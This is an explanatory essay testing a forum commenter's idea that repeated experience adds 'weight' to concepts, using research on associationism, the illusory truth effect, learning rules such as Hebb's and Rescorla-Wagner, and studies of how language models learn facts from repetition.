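# How repeated experience gives beliefs and concepts their weight in decisions

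## The proposal that experience adds up into the weight of a concept

Any theory of the mind must explain how past experience affects later choices. One of the oldest families of such theories is associationism, the view that experience links thoughts so that one later brings the other to mind. John Locke wrote about these links in 1690, David Hume built a theory of thinking on them in 1738, and versions survive in research on animal learning, social psychology and artificial neural networks. Statisticians have worked on the related question of how far a body of evidence should support a belief. Research on how someone with several considerations in mind settles on one action is mostly a separate literature.

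One proposal is that a single quantity explains how experience affects decisions. Each experience would add some weight to the ideas it involves, the weight would add up over a lifetime, and the person would act on the idea with the most weight.

A reader's comment in an online discussion of second-order desires proposes that an accumulated weighting makes one thought dominate another. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a heroin addict wants heroin and also wants not to want it, and something has to determine which desire prevails on a given evening. The commenter grants that a Freudian description correctly identifies the sources of such motives, but finds no way in it to rank them.

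This proposal is an informal conjecture. The commenter ran no experiment and cites none, and the only support given is that the model is consistent with how people behave. It is still a useful place to start because it can be divided into separate claims, some of which could be false while the others are true. Crump Lab's psychology course *PSYC 2530* likewise describes associationist claims in general as specific enough for evidence to count for or against them.

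### What the commenter claims

1. Repetition raises a concept's weight. Someone who constantly hears that "blonde people are dumb" gives the idea a little more weight each time.
2. An intense experience can do this almost at once. A person who discovers that fire burns skin does not need many more burns before fire weighs heavily as a thing to keep away from.
3. A counterexample lowers the weight and creates a pattern for the exception. The person who has absorbed the stereotype meets Sandy, who is blonde and intelligent. The stereotype loses some weight, and a new pattern, "Sandy is intelligent", attaches itself to "Sandy is a person" and "Sandy is blonde".
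4. Enough exceptions produce a new generalisation. Frequent meetings with Sandy, or with other intelligent blonde people, keep wearing the stereotype down until it makes no real difference to decisions. The concepts "intelligent" and "blonde" meanwhile gain weight together, and at some level the brain economises by forming one new concept, "blonde people are intelligent".
5. Weight fades unless something renews it. The commenter suspects that religious leaders urge regular attendance for this reason, perhaps without realising it. Each service makes up for what the religious concepts have lost since the last one, and it also adds weight to related concepts such as peer pressure.
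6. A decision works down the active concepts, starting with the heaviest, until one outweighs its competitors by an acceptable margin. For a person standing in the road with a car speeding towards them, this takes hardly any comparison. In other situations no concept stands out, and the person can decide only after bringing more concepts into the comparison.
7. Goals are whatever this process favours at the time. People are born with a good deal of weighting already in place (fight or flight is the commenter's example), and it remains while learning strengthens some paths and adds others. There is no separate class of concepts called goals.

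The last of these claims answers the puzzle about the addict. If a desire about a desire settles a conflict between desires, one can ask what settles a conflict at that higher level, and so on without end. The commenter's model has no levels, so the craving, the wish to be rid of it and the thought of tomorrow's shift at work all go into one comparison. When the situation changes, different concepts become active and the comparison starts again.

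The commenter also makes a somewhat separate claim about motivation, that people are as averse to incongruity as they are to fire. In the commenter's view, something like adrenaline drives people to resolve a clash between concepts, and if they can't find a factual explanation, they make one up. Someone who believes the stereotype could therefore resolve the clash Sandy presents by deciding that she only seems clever, or that she dyes her hair. It is then unclear why the stereotype should lose any weight.

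Another reader in the thread raised much the same doubt. This reader had heard that people who meet an intelligent blonde person like Sandy typically treat that person as an exception and go on believing that blonde people are dumb, since most people are very attached to their generalisations. The commenter agreed and suggested that it may take quite a few exceptions before people stop treating them as exceptions, particularly where peers keep reinforcing the original idea. Exceptions might get a bit of extra weight because they are novel, but not enough to offset a high level of reinforcement.

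That is a sensible answer, but the model fits any outcome until someone specifies how much weight a meeting removes and how much a repetition adds. If the stereotype weakens after the meeting with Sandy, the counterexample explains the change, and if it survives, repetition by the friends at the bar explains why.

### Concepts, beliefs and associations

A concept here is a mental representation that many different situations can activate. It can represent a kind, such as "fire", a property, such as "blonde", or a generalisation, such as "blonde people are dumb". Most philosophers would call the last of these a belief, but the commenter calls it a concept too.

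According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Anglophone philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. A person can believe something without thinking about it. The entry's example is Harry, who rarely thinks about his belief that plaid ties are hideous but still holds it as a standing disposition, which becomes an active thought when circumstances call it up. The commenter's model of decisions needs this distinction between holding a belief and actively thinking it, because only the concepts that a situation activates take part in the comparison.

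Beliefs also come in degrees, which philosophers commonly put on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open. On the standard account, that person should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the restaurant is open.

A belief produces action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. People who believe it will rain take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep off water and do not want to get wet. If the desire changes, the same belief leads to different behaviour. The commenter treats belief and desire as one, because the concept that weighs heavily after the burn is fire *as something unwanted*, which already includes an aversion. That may be harmless for fire, since nearly everybody shares the aversion,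 but it is less so for "blonde people are dumb". We can't tell what action that belief supports until we know whether the person holding it is hiring an accountant or choosing a seat on the train.

An association is simpler than a belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, Mandelbaum and Millière (2025) describe it as a causal link between mental states, where activating one activates the other with no reasoning in between. "Salt" brings up "pepper", for example, but that link is not a belief about salt. Similarly, a person in whom "green" reliably brings up "toucan" has not thereby thought that any toucan is green. One of the standing problems for associationists is to explain how links alone could add up to a thought of that form.

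Associations and beliefs also respond to different things. As Mandelbaum and Millière put it, telling someone that salt has nothing to do with pepper, or offering them $50,000 to stop associating the two, will not affect the association, whereas a good argument can at least sometimes change a belief. So a person could have the stereotype about blonde people as either an association or a belief. For some people, "blonde" might call up "dumb" even though they would sincerely deny that the stereotype is true.

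The claim that repetition adds weight closely resembles associationism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares association, in its simplest form, to a footpath that each use beats down and strengthens. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the name "Bare-Boned Association" for the idea that the present strength of the connection between X and Y depends, other things being equal, on how often the two have gone together in the past. The pairings need not come from observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* points out that someone who keeps thinking of X and then Y, for whatever reason, could also change the connection. That would cover a stereotype that a person has only heard from others. The fading of weight roughly corresponds to what the Crump Lab course calls the recency principle,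 which holds that recent events form stronger associations than remote ones.

The commenter, however, gives weight to a single concept, whereas associative strength describes the link between two, such as how strongly "fire" brings up "burn". Associationism does not define a strength for "fire" alone.

Reinforcement is another word that the thread uses loosely. When the commenter says that peers reinforce the stereotype, this mainly means that they repeat it. In the psychology of learning, reinforcement means that a good outcome makes a behaviour or thought more likely to recur. Edward Thorndike studied this by shutting cats in "puzzle boxes", where they learned, for example, to lift a lever because doing so opened the door. He drew on this work for his Law of Effect (1911), which states that a response becomes more likely in the same situation if it brings satisfaction and less likely if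 it brings discomfort. His separate Law of Exercise states that a response also becomes more closely associated with a situation the more often the two occur together. A friend who repeats the joke about blonde people falls under the Law of Exercise. If others laugh and the friend enjoys it, the Law of Effect also applies to the friend. The commenter doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

Learning can also weaken an association. Ivan Pavlov paired a bell with meat powder until his dogs salivated at the bell alone. If the bell keeps sounding without food, the dogs salivate less, a decline psychologists call extinction. This looks like the laboratory version of what Sandy does to the stereotype, though researchers haven't settled whether extinction breaks the old link or leaves it in place under a new one.

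Finally, a value here means a lasting disposition to steer decisions towards or away from something. Writers on rational agents often divide goals into terminal and instrumental ones. The LessWrong forum's page *terminal vs instrumental* gives the example of a person getting into a car, which is an instrumental goal because they do it to drive somewhere. Someone who eats chocolate simply because they enjoy it has a terminal goal. The commenter describes the model as having terminal goals that are transient. A goal can be both, because "terminal" means that a person wants something for its own sake, however long the wanting lasts. But a goal that disappears with the situation is not yet a value, so if this process is to produce values, something in the weights has to persist from one situation to the next.

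### Three meanings of "weight"

Most of the difficulty with the model is in the word "weight", which covers at least three quantities. (Engineers also use it for the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, but "parameters" does just as well for those and avoids the confusion.)

Associative strength, which learning theorists write as *V*, is how strongly one thing leads a learner to expect another. An example is how strongly the sound of a bell leads a dog to expect food.

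Evidence weight is the number of new observations a belief is worth, and so how firmly it should resist revision. It is separate from the belief's content, which is what the belief predicts now. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in his book on probability, in the chapter *The Weight of Arguments* (collected edition, 1978). The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, so new evidence can raise or lower it. Keynes argued that new evidence always increases the weight, however, because the conclusion then rests on more relevant evidence. He admitted that he was uncertain how much importance to attach to this, and he thought one could tell which of two arguments had the greater weight only in a restricted class of cases.

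Concept weight is how much influence a concept has on a decision when the situation activates it. The commenter's account of choice needs this quantity, which doesn't necessarily follow either of the other two.

Suppose an American homebody tries a new bakery once and gets stale bread. After that one loaf, she is confident enough that the bakery's bread will be stale that she walks past it every morning. She also believes that there is at least one church in Nice, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief of a matter with very little practical relevance. Everything she has learned about French cities supports this belief, but it has never affected anything she did.

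The story about Sandy shows the same separation. Suppose a man hears the stereotype from the same two friends every week for a year. His association between "blonde" and "dumb" may well get stronger, but his evidence barely changes, because the friends are repeating themselves and have not met anyone new. Whether the stereotype influences what he does depends on whether he ever has to judge a blonde person. When he meets Sandy, he should give the stereotype a lower probability, but the weight of his evidence, by Keynes's measure, goes up because he finally has an observation to go on.

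## What repetition alone does

A man who hears the same joke about blonde people from the same two friends every week gets no reward for listening and, after the first telling, no new evidence. If repetition alone adds weight to a belief, the stereotype should still influence him slightly more each time. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea for about a century, and their results depend a good deal on whether they measured what people do, believe or like.

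### Practice without feedback

Thorndike started out believing something close to the commenter's claim that weight fades unless something renews it. His law of exercise has two parts, which Simply Psychology's *Edward Thorndike* lists as the law of use and the law of disuse. Under the law of disuse, a connection weakens when it goes unused.

In the late 1920s Thorndike tested whether repetition alone is enough for learning. He had people close their eyes and try to draw four-inch lines over many sittings, and never told them how long their lines were. The law of exercise implies that if someone drew five-inch lines most often at the first sitting, those lines should become even more common later, because that response has had the most practice. Thorndike found no such drift, and people got no better at drawing four inches either. They do improve if somebody says "right" or "wrong" after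 each line.

In 1929 Thorndike said publicly that he had been wrong about the law of exercise. He kept the law of effect, so repetition still mattered in his theory, but mainly because it gives outcomes more chances to affect learning. *Prof. Edward L. Thorndike* (1949), an obituary, mentions his argument that people learning to ride a bicycle fall off much more often than they stay on. If frequency decided what they learned, they would learn to fall off instead of learning to ride.

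These results count against the general claim that repeating anything strengthens it. They bear less on the joke, because drawing a line is a movement a person makes, while the joke is a pairing of two ideas that someone else supplies. Hearing a pairing might have effects that practising a movement does not.

### A rule in which repetition is enough

The idea that activity alone strengthens connections came back in a theory of the brain. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection from the first to the second becomes more effective. Hebb put this in words, and later modellers turned it into a formula:

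Δs = η · x · y

Here *s* is the strength of the connection, Δ*s* is how much it changes, *x* and *y* are the activity of the two cells, and η is a small positive constant that sets the size of each step. The connection gets stronger whenever both cells are active together, whether or not anything good happens afterwards and whether or not the learner expected the second thing to follow the first. In the weekly joke, this implies that "blonde" and "dumb" become more tightly linked just because the friends keep saying them together.

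The problem with this rule is that *s* can only go up, because a cell's activity can't fall below zero. It also rises faster and faster, because a stronger connection makes the second cell more active. In the simplest case, only the first cell drives the second, so y = s · x. Substituting this into the rule gives Δs = η · x² · s, so the strength grows like money at compound interest. With x = 1 and η = 0.1, each pairing multiplies the strength by 1.1. It reaches about 117 times its starting value after 50 pairings and nearly 14,000 times after 100.

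Modellers have to add something to stop this. One option is a hard ceiling, and another is steady decay. Erkki Oja proposed a neater solution in 1982, which subtracts an amount that grows with the second cell's own activity:

Δs = η · y · (x − s · y)

In the same simple case, the change becomes η · *s* · (1 − *s*²), which approaches zero as *s* approaches 1. The commenter's model also needs a limit of this kind on growth. Fading and counterexamples can reduce weight, but the commenter never specifies how strongly, so we can't tell where the growth would end if the friends keep telling the joke and Sandy never turns up.

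### Statements that start to seem true

The best evidence that exposure changes belief comes from simple experiments with trivia. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students come to three sessions, two weeks apart. At each session the students read 60 plausible claims and rated their confidence in the truth of each one. Few of them were likely to know the answers. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and one false statement was that the capybara (a rodent) is the largest marsupial. Some statements appeared at every session, and students became more confident that these were true, whether or not they were. Their ratings of the unrepeated statements stayed the same. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

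Most later experiments used three repetitions or fewer, so we can learn little from them about a joke that someone hears every week. Hassan and Barber (2021) went up to 27 in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. In their second experiment, people looked at trivia statements on a screen for four seconds each and rated how interesting they found them. Eight of the statements appeared once, eight appeared nine times, eight 18 times and eight 27 times, in a single session of about an hour. A week later, the 57 people in the final sample rated these statements and 32 new ones for truth, on a scale from 1 to 6.

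The new statements got an average rating of 3.64. Statements that people had seen once got 4.26, and those they had seen nine, 18 and 27 times got 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. The first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight added an average of about 0.07 each, and the last 18 added an average of about 0.005 each. An earlier experiment with 51 people and up to nine showings produced much the same pattern.

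Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each further repetition adds less than the one before, but the total never stops rising. A logarithm did fit better than a straight line, but that was the only alternative they tested, so the result doesn't show whether belief keeps rising slowly or levels off. A logarithmic curve drawn through the ratings for new statements and for those shown 27 times predicts a rating of 3.90 after one showing, well below the 4.26 that people gave. The actual ratings rise faster at first and then flatten more. Hassan and Barber also note that the ratings seem to approach a limit after nine showings, and the differences beyond that point were not statistically significant.

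The flattening matters for the commenter's model because fading is unlikely to explain it. All the showings took place within about an hour, so the effect of the early ones had little time to wear off before the late ones. Instead, the later showings seem to have had less effect.

The usual explanation for the effect is fluency. People find a statement easier to take in when they have met it before, and they treat that ease as a sign of truth. Other sources of ease, such as an easy-to-read font, also raise truth ratings. On this account, the stereotype feels familiar to the man in the bar when it comes up, and he mistakes that feeling for a reason to believe it. He isn't drawing on a store of evidence that grows with each joke.

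A second explanation, the referential theory, is closer to the associationist picture. It holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and that people judge a statement true when those links are strong and coherent. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, attribute a restriction on the theory to Udry and Barber. If people hear the same two things connected in inconsistent ways, hearing them together often shouldn't make any one version seem truer. Often hearing "blonde" and "dumb" together would then not be enough to make "blonde people are dumb" seem truer, because "blonde people are not dumb" contains the same pair.

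### How large the effect is, and who escapes it

Ye and colleagues combined 366 measurements from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Hassan and Barber found a difference of about one standard deviation between repeated and new statements. They used more repetitions than most researchers, which may partly explain the larger effect, but their samples were also small, so their results are probably a better guide to how the effect changes with the number of repetitions than to how large it is.

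Ye and colleagues had some concerns about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. But those studies did not find reliably different effects from the rest, and there is little doubt that the effect exists.

Repetition raises belief even in statements that contradict what people already know, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) treat this as an established finding. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect in people whose existing convictions oppose the claims. The effect also persists when researchers pay people to be accurate. Earlier studies disagree about absurd claims. In one that Hassan and Barber cite, repetition raised belief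 even in "The earth is a perfect square", but Ye and colleagues mention others in which it did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements. Their own meta-analysis did not test whether implausibility makes a difference.

General warnings do little to reduce the effect of repetition on how true statements seem. When experimenters told people before the first exposure that some statements might be false, the average effect was 0.34, against 0.44 without a warning, and the difference was not reliable once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. Having people judge the truth of each statement when they first encounter it helps much more. The effect was only 0.10 in those studies, compared with 0.42 where people did an unrelated task such as rating interest, although the protection seems to wear off after about two days. Clearly indicating at the outset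 that a particular statement is false works best. The effect then reversed on average, to −0.18, so repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. Corrective feedback did better than a label alone, though only a few studies tested either.

A joke in a bar is close to the worst case, since nobody asks whether it is true and nobody corrects it. But the effect of repetition also depends on whether the audience suspects a motive. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system in which the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable in one way, but it also reduced belief by making readers trust the speaker less and suspect that he was trying to persuade them. If the man comes to think that his friends have a motive,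 the fiftieth joke may make him less inclined to believe them.

Attention matters too, though researchers don't fully understand how. Hassan and Barber suspect that their participants showed a larger effect because they were bored and only half attentive. But *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* reports that giving people something else to do at the same time can make the effect smaller.

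In all of these experiments, people rate how true a statement seems now. This measures the content of a belief, but not how firmly they would hold it against contrary evidence. After seeing 27 times that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days, someone could rate the figure as probably right and still abandon it as soon as a zookeeper disagreed.

### Liking and acting

Repetition also affects what people like. Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that people liked unfamiliar things, such as nonsense words and photographs of strangers, more when they had seen them more often. He called this the mere exposure effect because nothing pleasant had to accompany the exposure. The effect resembles illusory truth, and psychologists often explain both by fluency, but liking changes differently as exposures increase. A meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, which Hassan and Barber cite, found that liking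 rises up to about 62 exposures and then declines. Another meta-analysis found that attitudes to an advertisement improve for only about ten exposures and then get worse.

Hassan and Barber saw no decline in perceived truth, but they stopped at 27 showings, so they would have missed a peak near 62. Still, it seems quite possible that repetition can make people like a message less without making them believe it less. For example, most people know a jingle they can't stand but whose claims they have never thought to doubt.

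There is less evidence on whether people act on what they have heard repeatedly. The closest experiments concern sharing. Vellani and colleagues found that people were more willing to share statements they had encountered before, partly because the statements seemed more accurate (cited in Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, 2026). Repetition also makes unethical acts seem less unethical. These findings are limited evidence about action, though, because sharing a headline involves almost no effort or risk, and people may judge an act less harshly without being more likely to do it.

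Hassan and Barber cite an example from television for decisions with higher stakes. In early 2020, Sean Hannity told his Fox News viewers that COVID-19 was no worse than flu, while Tucker Carlson, on the same channel, warned of a serious threat. Researchers found that greater viewership of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with about a third more cases in mid-March and a third more deaths in early April. This finding doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the two audiences heard different messages and a single broadcast might have been enough to change what some viewers did. A test of repetition would need to compare audiences who heard the same message different numbers of times.

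Exposure reliably changes how true a claim seems and, within limits, how much people like a thing. Both differ from concept weight, the commenter's term for the influence a concept has on a decision. A man might find the stereotype quite plausible after a year of jokes and still hire the blonde accountant, because he bases his decision on her references.

### Fading and renewal

The commenter also claims that weight fades between exposures. As a simple example, suppose each weekly religious service adds 1 unit of weight to a person's religious concepts, and 80% of the total survives each week. After the first service the weight is 1. It fades to 0.8 by the second service, which raises it to 1.8. The third raises it to 2.44, and after ten services it is about 4.5. The weight just after a service, P, levels off when a week's fading removes exactly what a service adds, so P = 0.8P + 1, which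 gives P = 5.

Less frequent attendance lowers that level. Someone who goes every two weeks keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% between services.

| Attendance | Share kept between services | Weight just after a service | Weight just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 80% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Fortnightly | 64% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Every four weeks | 41% | 1.7 | 0.7 |

So the commenter's suspicion about regular attendance is at least coherent, and the arithmetic puts a limit on strengthening, which Hebb's rule lacks. But it also implies that someone who has attended every week for a year is at practically the same level as someone who has attended for forty years, and that if both stop, both fall from 5 to about 0.5 in ten weeks. That seems wrong for religion and for most other things people have done for forty years.

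The weak point is the fixed 80%, because how fast people forget depends on how they learned. People remember material better when its repetitions are spread out in time than when they come close together, which psychologists call the spacing effect. Wimmer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Learning over Weeks Versus Minutes Increases the Neural Representation of Value*, found a large difference of this kind for rewards. People saw pictures of landscapes and had to learn whether to answer "Yes" or "No" to each. For some pictures "Yes" usually won about 35 cents, and for others it usually lost about 25 cents. People learned one set of pictures over roughly two weeks, in one laboratory session and three short sessions at home, and another set in a single session, with the same number of trials for each.

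At the end of training, people could tell the winning pictures from the losing ones, both in the set they had learned over weeks and in the set they had learned in one session. In the second of two studies, with 31 participants, ratings of winning and losing pictures differed by 47 points on a 100-point scale for the set learned over weeks and by 53 points for the single-session set. Three weeks later, the gap was 39 points for the first set and 17 for the second. The single-session set was learned more recently, so if recent experience simply counted for more, that set should have had the larger gap.

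These people were learning from rewards, so the study doesn't show what bare exposure does, but it does show that an equal number of experiences can leave very unequal traces. After three weeks, the gap between winning and losing pictures was about 83% of its original size when people had learned slowly, and about 32% when they had learned in one go. If the loss was steady, about 94% and 68% of the gap remained from one week to the next. In the arithmetic for the religious services, keeping 94% a week would give a settled weight of nearly 17, and keeping 68% would give about 3. The exact numbers don't deserve much trust, since sermons differ from pictures of landscapes, but the settled weight depends heavily on the share kept each week, which the commenter treats as fixed.

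Spacing probably matters for bare repetition too. Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results from their laboratory in which spaced repetitions produced a larger illusory truth effect than closely packed ones. Bowes and Fazio cite a study that still found the effect after a month.

The encyclopedia article *Repetition and Learning* describes Anderson and Schooler's argument that how often people have needed a piece of information is a very good predictor of whether they will need it again. A memory that keeps what comes up often and lets the rest go would therefore be efficient, which may be why memory works this way. Such a memory works badly when someone else controls how often a thing comes up, as with advertisements or the friends in the bar.

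### How often a language model needs to meet a fact

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. During training, each batch of text slightly changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Researchers can control how many times the model is exposed to a given fact, which they can almost never do with people. The size of each change depends on how wrong the prediction was, so this is not repetition in Hebb's sense but a kind of learning that the next section describes. Still, nobody rewards the model for getting a fact right in conversation, and the tenth copy of a sentence carries no more evidence than the first.

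Chang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model gave each one. That probability rose every time the fact appeared, but the model lost part of the gain as it trained on other text. Gains could accumulate only if the fact reappeared soon enough to build on what remained of the earlier ones. This pattern is very close to that of the religious services, with other training text in place of the passing weeks.

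*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) also used invented facts, which the models could not have seen anywhere else. It added them to the training text of models with 360 million parameters, varied how often each fact appeared, and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000, along a roughly logarithmic curve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), whose work the paper cites, likewise found that models trained on artificial text with a fixed structure memorised facts almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures.

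Hassan and Barber's participants reached a plateau after about nine showings. They only had to find a statement more plausible than before, while the models had to pick the right answer, so the results don't show that people learn a hundred times faster. In both people and models, early exposures had far more effect than late ones.

In ordinary text, facts seem to take many more appearances to learn. This may be partly because researchers overcount the appearances. They can't easily find every sentence that expresses a fact in an enormous collection of text, so they often count how many times the text names the person or thing concerned. A page that mentions Marie Curie but not her birthplace then counts as an exposure to her birthplace. There may also be no exact point at which a model has learned a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) proposes measuring how recall improves with the number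 of encounters instead of looking for such a point.

Even with these difficulties, frequency is a good predictor. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), models are more likely to recall facts that appear often in their training text, and this pattern emerges early in training and grows stronger. Frequency also correlates with how a model represents things internally, which bears more directly on concepts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines linear representations, in which one simple mathematical operation takes the model's internal state for many different subjects, such as countries, to the matching answers, such as their capitals. These representations were so closely related to frequency that the researchers could estimate, with some accuracy, how often a term had appeared in training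 by looking inside the model. They say they can't claim frequency was the cause, because that would require retraining the model on altered text, which costs too much. The experiments with invented facts give stronger evidence of causation, because those researchers set the frequencies themselves.

A learner who already knows a lot may also gain more from each exposure. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that children got more and more out of what they heard as they went on, while small language models did not, though some of the models learned from 24 million words of recorded conversation with children. One natural explanation is that children use the words they know to work out new ones. If so, the weight an experience adds depends on what the learner already knows, and a model of learning that adds a fixed boost per experience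 would be wrong about children.

### Saying the same thing in different words

The studies so far measure how often a fact appears, but not how similar those appearances are. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) directly compares repeating the same statement of a fact with giving varied examples of it. The researchers further trained existing models with four and eight billion parameters on new facts under each condition, then tested them with new questions. Some questions required the models to apply the fact, combine it with another, or reason about what would follow if it were different.

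After verbatim repetition, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when approximately correct answers were accepted than under strict marking. They often came close to the fact but couldn't use it precisely. Models trained on varied examples did better under strict marking on questions that required flexible use, even though their training included no worked applications of that kind.

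A concept differs from a memorised sentence in that many different situations can activate it. Varied wording seems to build concepts better than identical wording does, which is a problem for any account that only counts exposures. If the same is true of people, a friend who tells the same joke fifty times does less to make the stereotype usable than a friend who works it into stories about drivers, colleagues and neighbours. The evidence from people is inconclusive. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the illusory truth effect averaged 0.63 when a statement was repeated in different words and 0.36 when it was repeated verbatim, but only 16 of the measurements involved different words, and the difference was not reliable. Truth ratings also don't measure whether people can use what they have heard.

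### When a claim repeats inside a conversation

Repetition can also affect a language model without changing its parameters. A model's answer depends on the text of the current conversation, so a claim repeated in that text might influence the answer. Griffin and colleagues tested this in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) with a now-obsolete OpenAI model. The model rated claims as truer when they had appeared earlier in the conversation, but repetition had no significant effect on how interesting, important or positive it rated them. This pattern resembled the illusory truth effect rather than a general preference for the familiar.

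In 2026, Bouleimen and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with four newer, small models. Each model played a social media user and went through five news feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed, and the others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated claim and three unseen claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the change in average rating associated with repetition.

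| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. That reading is generous, since its ratings of sentiment and importance also rose considerably. Qwen rated repeated claims higher on every measure, with the largest increase in importance, which looks more like a mere exposure effect. Llama rated repeated claims slightly truer but lower on the other measures. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and it rated repeated claims less interesting.

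Five repetitions raised truth ratings by one point in two of the models but barely raised them in the other two. Differences between the feeds a claim appeared in accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the claims themselves. Repetition, the kind of rating and the choice of model together accounted for about 6%.

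## Associative strength and learning from surprise

In Hassan and Barber's experiment with trivia, the first showing of a statement raised its truth rating slightly more than the next eight showings combined. Most theories of learning predict this kind of flattening because they make the amount learned depend on surprise, and a statement becomes less surprising as it is repeated.

In these theories, learning changes associative strength, *V*. Surprise is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected.

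### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule of this kind in 1972. It gives the change in *V* for one cue, such as a bell, on one trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- α is the salience of the cue, meaning how noticeable it is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- β is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the outcome, such as food or a shock.
- λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. It is 0 on a trial where the outcome doesn't come.
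- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial.

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The product αβ works as a learning rate: one experience changes *V* by that fraction of the error. Suppose a bell is the only cue, αβ is 0.2 and λ is 1.

| Pairing of bell and food | Prediction error | Added to V | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
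| 3 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

After 20 pairings *V* is 0.99, and the next pairing adds only 0.002. The strength stops growing once the food is no longer a surprise, so this rule doesn't need the extra term that Hebb's rule needed to prevent endless growth.

If the food stops coming after the fifth pairing, λ drops to 0 and the prediction error becomes negative. *V* then loses a fifth of its value each time the bell rings, and falls from 0.67 to 0.54, 0.43, 0.34, 0.28 and 0.22. (The response often returns later, which the rule can't explain, because it keeps no record of how *V* reached its present level.)

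Real learning curves tend to level off. Bach Lab's *Benchmark list* (2026), which grades findings on conditioning by how well established they are, gives this one an A. But the finding is about group averages. If each animal learned in one sudden jump and the jumps came at different times, the average would still rise smoothly.

The truth ratings for trivia follow much the same shape. If each showing closes 54% of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 4.79, starting from the average for new statements, the predicted ratings are all within 0.1 points of the actual ones. This curve fits much better than the logarithmic one, but it has two adjustable numbers and only four ratings to match, and a truth rating isn't a measure of *V*.

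### Blocking and overexpectation

A flattening learning curve is weak evidence that surprise drives learning, because boredom could also flatten it. The sum, ΣV, is a more distinctive part of the rule because it gives all the cues present a single shared prediction error. What an animal learns about a light therefore depends on what it already expects from a noise that comes with it.

Leon Kamin reported the most famous example in the late 1960s. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, describes the design. Kamin first trained rats to press a bar for food. Frightened rats stop pressing, so a drop in pressing measures fear. The experiment then had three steps:

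1. The experimental group heard a noise followed by a foot shock, 16 times. The control group skipped this step.
2. Both groups got the noise and a light together, followed by the shock, eight times.
3. Kamin turned on the light alone and measured how much the rats kept pressing.

The score is the number of presses during the light divided by the total number of presses during the light and in an equal period just before it. A score of 0 means the rats stopped pressing during the light, and 0.5 means the light made no difference. The control group scored about 0.05, so those rats were very afraid of the light. The experimental group scored 0.45 and showed almost no fear.

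Both groups had experienced eight pairings of the light with the shock. That was plenty for learning, since about eight pairings of the light alone with the shock brought the score down to roughly 0.05 in other rats. Earlier training with the noise had somehow prevented the rats from learning about the light, an effect psychologists call blocking. Kamin also found blocking when he swapped the light and the noise.

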